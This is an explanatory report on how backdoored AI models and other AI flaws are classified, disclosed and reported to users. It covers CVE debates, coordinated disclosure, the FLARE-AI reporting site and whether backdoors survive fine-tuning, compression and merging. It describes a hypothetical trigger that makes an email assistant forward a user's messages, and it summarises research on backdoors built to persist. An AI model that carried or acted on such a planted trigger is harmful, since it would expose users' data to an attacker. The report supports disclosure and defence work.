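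A demographic bias usually does not count as a vulnerability because it has no security impact. The services tested in *Gender Shades* treated darker-skinned women unfairly by misclassifying them, but no attacker gained anything. A model that writes less secure code for some customers does have a security impact, but a numbering authority might still assign identifiers only to the insecure programs and treat the model's higher failure rate as a statistical property.

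A jailbreak that works on many models breaks the policies of the models' developers, and some security experts call this a vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers report vulnerabilities, used the word for a single jailbreak in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). Three months later it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The center numbers these notes separately from CVE. Under the CVE rules, getting past a detector generally doesn't count as a vulnerability unless the product is claimed to detect that specific pattern. Assigning CVE identifiers would also be awkward, because products that share vulnerable code share one identifier, but products that don't should each get their own. A jailbreak that worked on 50 unrelated models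 might therefore need 50.

### The case for keeping identifiers off models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. In one form of SQL injection, an attacker uses crafted queries to extract secrets from a database one bit at a time. The database is working as designed, and the fault is in the application that let the queries through. NVIDIA's security team argues that a model that responds to a jailbreak or reveals training data is also working as designed. The application's developer can restrict access, monitor queries and filter answers, so a CVE identifier for the application leads to a fix. An identifier for the model would only restate that models of its kind have this weakness.

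NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have an identifier. The table applies them to the four cases.

| | Did the model itself fail in a way that breaches security? | Is the problem specific to this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the file | No, the loading software ran the code | No, the same code could be in any file of that format |
| Planted trigger | Yes, if the planted behaviour is a security risk | Yes |
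| Demographic bias | Usually not | Sometimes |
| Jailbreak that works on many models | No, in NVIDIA's view | No |

Only the planted trigger can pass both tests. NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored weight file may warrant an identifier because it is "a discrete, trackable artifact". But it considers this a narrow exception and thinks that checking where data and files come from is often a better answer.

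The database comparison is much less convincing for backdoors than for jailbreaks. A developer trying to block SQL injection knows what database commands look like, but a backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary phrase that only the attacker knows. Checking a weight file's origin would catch a tampered copy, but not a backdoor that came from the original trainer's data. In that case, the only useful thing to name in a warning is the weight file.

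### The case for a catalogue of harmful models

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that the CVE Program has a blind spot because it covers vulnerabilities but not harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The company wants a catalogue of AI security risks with its own identification system, built into trusted frameworks such as CVE. It expects organisations to adopt the new identifiers faster this way because they already use those frameworks.

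The CVE rules are more open than Palo Alto Networks suggests, since they allow identifiers for products that someone has modified to contain backdoors. In practice, though, the company seems to be right, because no CVE identifier for a backdoored weight file appears to be publicly documented. NVIDIA doesn't name one when it describes its exception.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The agents labelled 1.57% (roughly 2,000) as relevant to AI. About two thirds of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. The other third, about 670 records, involved attacks on AI systems themselves and could include a poisoned model.

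The AI Vulnerability Database, run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, already gives AI problems their own identifiers. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts only 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023. A new catalogue would need many more entries before a company had much reason to check its models against it.

### A wider category of flaw

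In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue that "security vulnerability" is too narrow a category for AI. They propose the term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. They would judge behaviour against the model card, a document that describes what a model is for, and would extend the card to include measurable promises and known limitations.

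For example, a malware detector's model card might allow it to miss 10% of malicious files and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Three missed files would not prove a flaw, because some mistakes are expected, but a 20% miss rate on a representative sample would. If the distributor rejected the report, an independent panel could settle the dispute and examine data too sensitive to show the reviewer. Reviewers could also report some biases, such as demographic bias in a model's images when its card promises there is none.

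However, an average error rate is a poor way to judge a backdoor. Suppose the malware detector normally misses 8% of malicious files but misses every one that contains a trigger. If one malicious file in 10,000 contains the trigger, the overall miss rate rises to only 8.01%, well within the promised 10%. The reviewer would have to measure the miss rate on files with the trigger separately. Cattell and colleagues allow for such cases, since they consider an easy way around a spam filter worth reporting even though individual missed emails are not, and they accept that some failures are intolerable even once.

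The distributor also writes the model card against which flaws are judged. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a model from the French company Mistral, and accept that the same behaviour could be a flaw in one model but not in another. A bias might therefore not count as a flaw if the card is vague, although a secret trigger would violate almost any honest card.

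Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *FLARE-AI* with a definition of a flaw that doesn't depend on the card. They define it as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. All four test cases can qualify. The paper also compares 12 reporting systems and finds that four, including Anthropic's and Google's, accept only vulnerabilities, so these four may not accept a reviewer's report of bias.

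### What official guidance covers

The CVE Program has been trying to settle this question since August 2024, when it formed an AI working group. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that the group's survey on when to assign identifiers had produced "surprisingly mixed results". The group was still working out how to distinguish models, systems, architecture and parameters (including weights). The CVE Board (2025) agreed that month to explain the group's recommendations in a blog post, and on February 18 the program published guidance on identifiers for AI-related vulnerabilities.

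In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, describes some of the group's early conclusions about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Attacks that only evade detection generally don't qualify for a CVE identifier, but attacks can qualify if they produce a classic weakness, such as hidden functionality or exposure of personal data. "Hidden functionality" is a fair description of a backdoor, but these conclusions concern prompts rather than weights. Keller adds that poisoned models typically don't get identifiers.

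In October 2025, the working group presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025). The playbook focused on prompt injection and bugs in the software that loads model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. The CVE Program has since turned much of its attention to vulnerabilities that AI finds. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for AI companies that want to assign identifiers to these vulnerabilities, and does not mention model weights.

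A CVE record must also state the type of vulnerability, preferably using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of underlying weaknesses that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. One category in the list, CWE-1446, is *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*. As of April 2026, it had four entries: poor handling of adversarial inputs, poor checking of outputs, poor separation of instructions from other text in prompts, and insecure inference parameters. Inference parameters are settings such as how randomly the model chooses words, not the model's weights.

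None of the entries in the category is for poisoning or backdoors, and nobody may use the category itself to classify a real vulnerability. But MITRE notes that most weaknesses are insecure behaviours, whether they come from code, configuration or data. On that view, a backdoor learned from data could be a weakness, and a vulnerability record could classify it under a more general entry elsewhere in the list.

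OpenAI is a numbering authority for its own products, and its November 2025 policy covers security vulnerabilities in "software that we distribute" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI generally doesn't reserve identifiers for problems on its servers, and the policy excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. The policy doesn't mention weights, so it is unclear whether a backdoor in gpt-oss-120b would receive an identifier. OpenAI distributes the model's weights, which favours assigning one, but it could also classify the backdoor as model behaviour and decline.

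OpenAI would have the first chance to assign an identifier. If the backdoor was already public and OpenAI refused or didn't reply within 72 hours, a higher authority in the CVE Program would have to decide whether it was a vulnerability. AI companies commonly exclude at least jailbreaks from the scope of their disclosure policies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found jailbreaks in scope only 27% of the time. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities at all.

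### What an identifier achieves without a patch

Much of the disagreement is about what users could do with a vulnerability identifier. They can usually install a corrected version of ordinary software, but a backdoored model has no faulty line of code to correct, so the distributor may have to retrain or withdraw it. NVIDIA argues that identifiers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and that assigning them to anything else adds noise.

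Under the CVE rules, numbering authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, even for products that no longer receive updates. A company that learns its model has a backdoor can switch to another model, go back to an earlier version or remove the model's access to email and files. The identifier gives the company's security staff, its suppliers and the distributor a common name for the problem while they do this.

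A company can act on a record only if it knows it has the affected model. At the October 2025 workshop, the CVE Program announced that records would be able to include package addresses, which identify software by where it is hosted. An address for the original model wouldn't match a compressed copy uploaded under another name. If numbering authorities treated weights as shared code, the original and the copy would share one identifier, and the record could list both. But someone would first have to establish that the copy came from the original.

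CVE identifiers would work badly against an attacker who uploads hundreds of malicious models under throwaway names. The attacker could replace each model faster than anyone could write a record, and the repository could delete the model without one. Identifiers would be more useful for a popular model from an established distributor, because deleting the original leaves downloaded copies in use. A CVE record might reach more users than the public warnings that Nguyen and colleagues studied, because scanners that companies already run would pick it up. But there is no known CVE record for a backdoored weight file, so there is no evidence either way.

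A mistaken vulnerability record could drive users away from a clean model. When a numbering authority can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, the rules favour assigning an identifier, but the authority should first have reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists. A working trigger would probably meet that standard, but a scanner's flag alone rarely would. A distributor that disagreed could dispute the record, which the program can mark as disputed without removing.

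## Reporting a finding to those who can act on it

A reviewer who has found a working trigger can report it without waiting for a CVE identifier. The harder decisions are whom to tell first and how long to keep the trigger from everyone else. Coordinated disclosure, the established procedure in software security, works best when the supplier wants to fix the problem and can do so within weeks. The supplier of a backdoored model may not want to fix it, or may not be able to fix it that quickly.

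### Disclosure in ordinary software

In the early years of computer security, some researchers published vulnerabilities as soon as they found them, and some suppliers refused to admit that the vulnerabilities existed. According to Aspen Digital, users suffered as a result. Coordinated disclosure gives the supplier time to fix the problem before the details become public.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made image lets an attacker take over any computer that opens it in a certain photo editor. The procedure has five steps:

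1. **Private report.** The researcher sends the supplier the image, the editor's version number and a description of what happens.
2. **Confirmation.** The supplier's engineers open the image in the same version, see the problem and find the faulty code.
3. **Agreed delay.** The two sides choose a publication date, often 45 to 90 days after the report.
4. **Fix.** The supplier writes a patch, and the researcher may test it.
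5. **Joint publication.** The supplier releases the patch and an advisory, and the researcher publishes the details. The advice in guidance covered by CPO Magazine is to put the advisory in a standard machine-readable format on a page without a login or paywall.

If the supplier doesn't answer, the researcher tries other contacts and then asks a coordinator for help. If the supplier has still done nothing by the disclosure deadline, the researcher can publish anyway. Suppliers know this, which gives them a reason to reply.

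### What a coordinator does

A coordinator is an organisation that passes reports between researchers and suppliers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has done this since 1988. It works out which organisations need to know about a vulnerability, contacts them and publishes a notice. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

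Many suppliers have never received a vulnerability report. Some are small or new, while others are experienced engineering firms that have only recently connected their products to the internet. CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial and anger. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model is probably even less prepared.

One of CERT/CC's early AI cases had no obvious supplier. It concerned classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. Attackers can make such classifiers give wrong answers by subtly altering the input. The inventors of gradient descent couldn't fix other people's products, and CERT/CC had no list of the products that used it. A backdoored model is easier to report because somebody published the file, but finding every product that contains it is just as hard.

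CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* says that suppliers often build models they can't examine into products, and that a product may depend on a particular version of someone else's model. CERT/CC also reports that people in AI disagree about what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

### A trigger in a popular model

Suppose a reviewer tests a popular open-weight model as an email assistant and finds that a certain phrase makes the model forward the user's messages to an outside address. The phrase works in 46 of 50 trials and has almost no effect on the parent model. The table shows where the procedure changes.

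| Step | Photo editor | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The supplier made a mistake | The distributor may have planted the backdoor |
| Confirmation | Engineers find the faulty code | The distributor can repeat the trials but has no faulty line to find |
| Agreed delay | Weeks to write a patch | Possibly months to retrain |
| Fix | New code replaces the old | New weights may keep part of the backdoor |
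| Publication | Attackers have to build an attack from the details | Attackers only have to type the phrase |

Before contacting anyone, the reviewer should save the model's files, their hashes and the page that describes them, in case the distributor replaces them. Posting a hash of the finished report also helps, because the reviewer can later release the report and prove that it existed when the hash was posted. Until then, the hash reveals nothing about the contents.

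At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, participants described a surge of AI-generated vulnerability reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Overloaded suppliers may struggle to confirm a finding before the publication date, and their security staff could easily mistake a claim about a strange trigger phrase for another false alarm. Speakers asked for short reports with evidence that the recipient can reproduce, so the reviewer should begin with the exact input and the trial results, and put the scanner's output in an appendix.

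Other people need to test the trigger phrase too. In *Securing AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) point out that a security team can usually tell from a version number whether ordinary software is vulnerable. This is harder with machine learning because users adapt their models, and an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. A company that has fine-tuned the email model would have to try the phrase on its own version.

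Lohn and Hoffman recommended sharing working attacks more often. They considered this less risky than sharing attacks on ordinary software, because attacks on machine learning tended to be unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from image recognition could fail if a single frame showed the launcher from the wrong angle. That argument doesn't apply to planted triggers, some of which work almost every time. Sharing a trigger is therefore more useful and more dangerous than their analysis suggests.

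The fix is also less certain. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image classifiers resist altered inputs, in which the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62% and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Backdoors are a different problem, and the experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Iwahana and colleagues suggest that removing one can reduce accuracy much less. But a distributor may decide that full retraining isn't worth the money. OpenAI once found a bug that affected GPT-3 and chose not to spend an estimated $4.6 million on retraining.

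Retraining on the same data could also bring the backdoor back, so the distributor first has to use the trigger to find the poisoned examples. The reviewer should then test the new weights with variations on the trigger phrase as well as the original, because a quick fix might teach the model to ignore only the exact wording.

### How long to keep the trigger secret

A researcher who finds an ordinary bug may be the only person who knows about it, but whoever planted a trigger in a model almost certainly knows it is there. Keeping the trigger secret therefore protects users from other attackers, but not from the person who planted it.

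A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let T be the number of days before publication and a the number of successful attacks a day by people who already know the trigger. After publication, users remain exposed for another w days, with b attacks a day. The total harm is then:

H = aT + bw

Delaying publication reduces harm only if it shortens the exposure afterward enough to prevent more attacks than occur during the delay. The table uses invented numbers, including 200 attacks a day after publication.

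| Choice | Days before publication | Days exposed afterwards | Total if the planter makes 5 attacks a day | Total if the planter makes 50 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0 | 14 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Prepare temporary protection first | 14 | 4 | 870 | 1,500 |
| Wait for a retrained model | 180 | 3 | 1,500 | 9,600 |

The two-week delay does best in both cases, but only because the example assumes that temporary protection works nearly as well as a new model. That protection might be withdrawing the file or filtering out the phrase. If neither worked and the planter rarely used the trigger, waiting for the retrained model could be better. The reviewer usually won't know how often the planter uses the trigger.

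Lohn and Hoffman also favour this kind of protection over waiting for a complete fix. They want disclosures to inform a model's supplier and also the people who run it, who may have to protect themselves. They contrast this with a British government policy of not disclosing vulnerabilities in software that is unsupported or insecure by design, on the grounds that fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. If a government treated machine learning models the same way, users might never hear about their flaws.

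The reviewer could publish a warning that names the file and the planted behaviour but leaves out the trigger phrase. Users could then stop using the model, but they couldn't test their own versions for the phrase or filter it out. The phrase might not stay secret, because anyone can download the weights, and if Microsoft's scanner found it, an attacker with a similar tool could too.

Another option is to give the phrase privately to the repository and the largest companies that run the model. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the phrase, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five recipients and 45% with 30.

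### Whom to tell first

The distributor is usually the first choice to receive a report because it is best placed to investigate and can replace the official file. But a distributor that planted the backdoor could destroy records, swap the file or use the trigger one last time. Even at an honest company, the report might reach the employee responsible for the backdoor. The distributor may also keep the report to itself. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors or make them public.

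A repository such as Hugging Face can preserve the file and its upload history, then stop further downloads. It can't retrain the model or recall copies that people already have, and a sudden removal would alert whoever planted the backdoor and other attackers. A vulnerability coordinator can check the trigger independently and set a disclosure date that the distributor doesn't control, but it has other reports to handle and still needs the distributor's help to find the cause.

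Telling everyone about a backdoor at once prevents anyone from suppressing the report. But CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one is available. Publishing immediately makes the most sense when attackers are already using the trigger widely or somebody else has published it.

For the email model, the reviewer should probably tell the coordinator first, then the repository so that it can preserve the evidence, and the distributor a few days later. An honest distributor would learn of the finding a few days later than it could have, but the evidence would already be safe if the distributor turned out to be dishonest.

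The best order of notification also depends on where the backdoor is. If it is only in a compressed copy that a third party uploaded, the coordinator could first tell the developer of the original model, who has reason to help. If a company offers the model only as a service, the coordinator should reproduce the behaviour before anyone contacts the company, because there is no public file to preserve and the company could change the model as soon as it learns of the problem.

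A reviewer who finds a bias has less reason to withhold the details than one who finds a backdoor, unless attackers could exploit the bias. Advance notice can still be useful, as in Buolamwini and Gebru's audit.

### The 2025 proposals

In *Position*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), 34 experts in machine learning, software security, law and policy, proposed a fuller system for reporting AI flaws. They called for standard flaw reports, better disclosure programmes at AI companies and shared infrastructure for passing reports on.

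Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, outline a standard report that identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also say how often the output appears, such as 46 times in 50 trials. Tags help the recipient decide which reports to deal with first.

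Many companies offer only an email address for reports. Longpre and Appel want companies to provide an interface where anonymous reporters can follow progress and answer questions. They also want companies to accept reports of safety problems as well as security ones, and to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules.

Their third proposal is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to the data suppliers, developers, repositories, app makers and government agencies concerned, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

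The centre would help most when the distributor is dishonest. A company that planted a backdoor could suppress a report of it even if its disclosure programme were excellent, but it couldn't easily do so if the centre, as an outside body, had a copy and chose the publication date. But a centre that stored many unpublished triggers would be an attractive target for attackers.

Longpre and Appel are especially concerned with flaws that transfer between similar systems, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. A backdoor instead spreads from a model to its copies and derivatives. The centre would therefore have to trace who built on the affected model, and competitors with unrelated models would have less need for a warning.

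### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting AI flaws, puts part of this plan into practice. Its design draws on Longpre and colleagues' comparison of 12 existing reporting systems. Three of these allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The table compares six of the 12 with FLARE-AI. MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems, and the AI Incident Database collects cases of harm, mainly from the news.

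| | Systems covered | Problems accepted | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google | Its own | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 8–9 |
| OpenAI's security form | Its own | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 4 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | No | Yes | 15 |
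| AI Incident Database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | Yes | No | 7 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | Yes | Yes | 6 |

Of the 12 existing reporting systems, only CERT/CC's covers every company's models, allows anonymous reports, coordinates with others and has a route to publication. That makes it the obvious place to report the email trigger. But it accepts only vulnerabilities, so a reviewer who has found an ordinary bias has no equivalent system for reporting it.

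Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, incident databases and universities. Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers said they needed to know the exact version of a model and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

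The team's answer was a form that changes with the reporter's answers. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the site blocks the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The email trigger would presumably count as a vulnerability if nobody had used it, and as a security incident if someone had stolen messages with it.

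The reporter then sees only the relevant questions. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. In response to the consultation, the team made contact details optional and added an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. Academic researchers also doubted that an outsider could tell whether training data had caused a flaw, and suggested making that question optional. Making it optional is sensible for backdoors, because a reviewer can often demonstrate the behaviour without knowing how it got there.

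Once the reporter has answered the questions, the software turns the answers into a structured file that other organisations' systems can read. The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone, and the site doesn't store reports centrally. To send the report, the reporter chooses from a list of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, and the site is designed to send it to all the chosen recipients at once. The software preselects recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. A reviewer who suspects the distributor should check the preselected recipients before sending, because they will probably include the distributor.

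### Use since the launch

FLARE-AI went online as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in the announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients, and the reporter had to send the file separately. There appear to be no public figures on how many reports people have filed or how many flaws the reports have helped fix.

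CERT/CC is one of the organisations connected to FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notices. For a backdoor, the connection to CERT/CC may matter more than the form, because CERT/CC can follow up with a distributor that ignores the first message.

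Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted mostly North American and European organisations. The AI developers they list include Meta, Google and OpenAI but no Chinese company, even though Chinese open-weight models are now common in American products. A reviewer with a finding about one of those models may still have to find a contact at the company or rely on CERT/CC to do so.

Companies are also proposing new channels. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a confidential exchange of reports on security incidents and near misses involving AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face, which runs the main model repository, helped lead the drafting, so the exchange could give reviewers another way to reach it. But reviewers will have to fill in a separate form unless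 the exchange accepts the same structured file as FLARE-AI.

FLARE-AI also doesn't yet address backdoors and other flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which Longpre and colleagues leave for future work. A report on the email model could reach its distributor and CERT/CC, but someone would still have to track down the compressed copies, the fine-tuned versions and the products built on them.

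## Warning people who already use the model

Suppose the distributor of the email model accepts the report and replaces the backdoored file with a clean one. Everyone who downloaded the old file still has it. An open-weight model runs without contacting its distributor, so those copies keep working with the backdoor in place. Other people may also have made new models from the old one, and replacing the original doesn't change them.

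### What happens to the backdoor in each copy

Suppose a base model contains a backdoor. A company has fine-tuned the model, a hobbyist has compressed it, someone else has merged two fine-tuned versions of it by averaging their weights, and a cloud company offers the original as a hosted service.

| Version | Does the original file's hash match? | Is the backdoor likely to survive? | Who could contact the users? |
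|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | No, unless the changes are in a separate adapter | Often weakened, but not if the attacker planned for fine-tuning | The company, if it knows its customers |
| Compressed | No | Often, though test results conflict | Usually nobody |
| Merged | No | Probably, if both models came from the backdoored base | Usually nobody |
| Hosted service | Yes, but customers can't check | Yes | The cloud company, through customer accounts |

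Fine-tuning removes many simple backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to refuse to answer when a film review ended with a trigger. They then fine-tuned the models as an unsuspecting user might, first on clean reviews and then mainly on programming and maths. When the trigger was a string of rare tokens, its success rate in a Llama model fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second.

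They also designed triggers to last, using a search program to pick tokens for which learning the backdoor and learning the legitimate task changed the model in similar ways, so that more training on the task would reinforce the backdoor. These triggers still worked at least 99% of the time after both rounds. The second round included some film reviews, since users often add data from an earlier task to stop a model from forgetting it. Without the reviews, the triggers worked 67% of the time in one model, but its accuracy on reviews also dropped, from 88% to 81%. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion weights. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a related attack on coding agents, designed to survive fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

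A weakened backdoor can still be dangerous. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor triggered by the length of the input made a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning, so a company's usual accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem.

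The evidence on compression is mixed. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors worked more than 90% of the time at every level of compression. Compression also hid them from detectors, which succeeded in 2 of 10 tests on the full-size models and in none after compression to 8 bits. The detectors, such as Neural Cleanse, were designed for classifiers, so this result is weak evidence about chatbots. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Compression usually either left the backdoor working or ruined the model, with exceptions such as a backdoor that worked 96% of the time at 4 bits and not at all at 8.

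By contrast, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* found that rounding the weights to 4 bits stopped the planted output in all three language models where it had worked before. The rounding was cruder than the methods used to make the compressed files people usually download, and the test did not show whether the models were still useful afterward.

Compression can also activate a backdoor. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes models that behave almost normally until they are compressed, then misbehave up to 96% of the time in one test. Finding no backdoor in the original model therefore doesn't show that its compressed copies are safe.

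Merging two models produces a weighted average of their weights:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

If only the first model has a backdoor and α is 0.5, merging halves the weight change behind the backdoor, which can be enough to disable it. *BadJudge* (2025) treats merging as a defence. But *Merge Hijacking* (2025) presents language model backdoors designed to survive merging, and *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes their success rates as high. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) cites an attack in which several models seem harmless until someone merges them.

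Dilution is less likely in the example here because both merged models come from the same backdoored base. Let W₀ be the clean weights, B the change that created the backdoor, and F₁ and F₂ the changes from the two rounds of fine-tuning. The merged model is then:

α(W₀ + B + F₁) + (1 − α)(W₀ + B + F₂) = W₀ + B + αF₁ + (1 − α)F₂

All of B is still there, whatever the value of α. The fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor, but averaging does not dilute B.

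### What Hugging Face does about earlier downloads

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and shows a warning on a model's page if it finds any. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the repository appears safe again once its owner removes the flagged file. *Malware Scanning* doesn't describe any message to people who have already downloaded the file. Malware scans miss backdoors in a model's weights, so someone would have to add a warning about one by hand.

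Distributors usually can't contact these people either. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that gives publishers a record of every download request. The service replaces each user's identity with an irreversible hash, so publishers can estimate how many people downloaded a model and in which countries, but can't email them. Hugging Face may be able to identify downloaders who were logged in, but its documentation describes no system for notifying them.

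Gated models are an exception. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that people who request access must share their username and email address with the distributor. This gives the distributor a contact list, but the list leaves out anyone who later got a copy from one of those people.

A company that hears about a backdoored model may not know whether its staff downloaded it. Hugging Face offers organisations a page showing how much data each member has downloaded, but its *Download Analytics* notes that the page doesn't record which repositories or files were downloaded. The company would have to search its own computers and code for the model.

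The person who finds the problem may have to issue the warning. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository posing as an OpenAI privacy tool. HiddenLayer told Hugging Face and published an advisory for people who had already installed the files. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the repository, although the attacker may have inflated that number.

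Removing a model from one site may also leave copies on another. In November, a researcher found five malicious models on Hugging Face with 2,428 downloads between them. Hugging Face disabled all five, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a copy was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. The danger also depended on the download date, because earlier copies of two models contained the malware but not the instructions that led users to run it (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). A warning therefore has to identify the affected versions as well as the model's name. In these cases the attackers had added malicious code or instructions to the files, but a backdoor in the weights would present the same problem.

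Users sometimes preserve deleted models. After Civitai banned models that imitate real people, its users organised to copy them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in 2025. Deletion can also create a new danger. Unit 42 showed that when an author's account is deleted, an attacker can register the same name and upload a malicious model, which any software that fetches the original by name would then download. It would be safer to block downloads but keep the page up with a warning.

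To ask for a warning without revealing the trigger, a reviewer should contact Hugging Face's security staff privately. The report button on a repository's page opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

### Ancestry, signatures and component lists

Warning users of derivative models requires identifying those models. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from in a "base model" tag. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to find 419 models fine-tuned from 136 flagged ones. Only 43 of the 419 were flagged themselves. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, had 24 fine-tuned versions and appeared in 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face. Most of the 24 had not been scanned.

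A repository could automatically follow the tags to find every descendant of a backdoored model and add a notice that the descendant comes from a model with a known backdoor and needs testing. It shouldn't call the descendant backdoored, because fine-tuning may have removed the behaviour. The main weakness is missing tags, because the repository can't trace any model below a missing link. If uploaders record 70% of the links between parents and children, only about a third of three-link chains will be complete (0.7³ = 34%).

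People who work with models also have trouble tracing where they came from. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model further back than its immediate parent. Over 40% of each group named scattered information as an obstacle, and at least 40% named undocumented base models. When they suspected a flaw in a parent model, both groups relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing its ancestry. The sample was small, and people who care about documentation may have been more likely to answer.

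Software can sometimes identify a model's parent when it isn't documented. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the method found 80% to 90% of the real parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it identified were correct. It works with black-box access, so it could also help identify the model behind a hosted service. However, it requires a list of possible parents, and a match shows only that the models are related, not that the backdoor survived.

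In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so users can check that the files came from the signer and that nobody has changed them. But the signature stays valid after someone discovers a backdoor, so it can't warn users about one. It also doesn't carry over to derivative models. The people who make those models could sign a statement naming the parent's hash, which would be harder to forge than a tag, but doing so would be voluntary.

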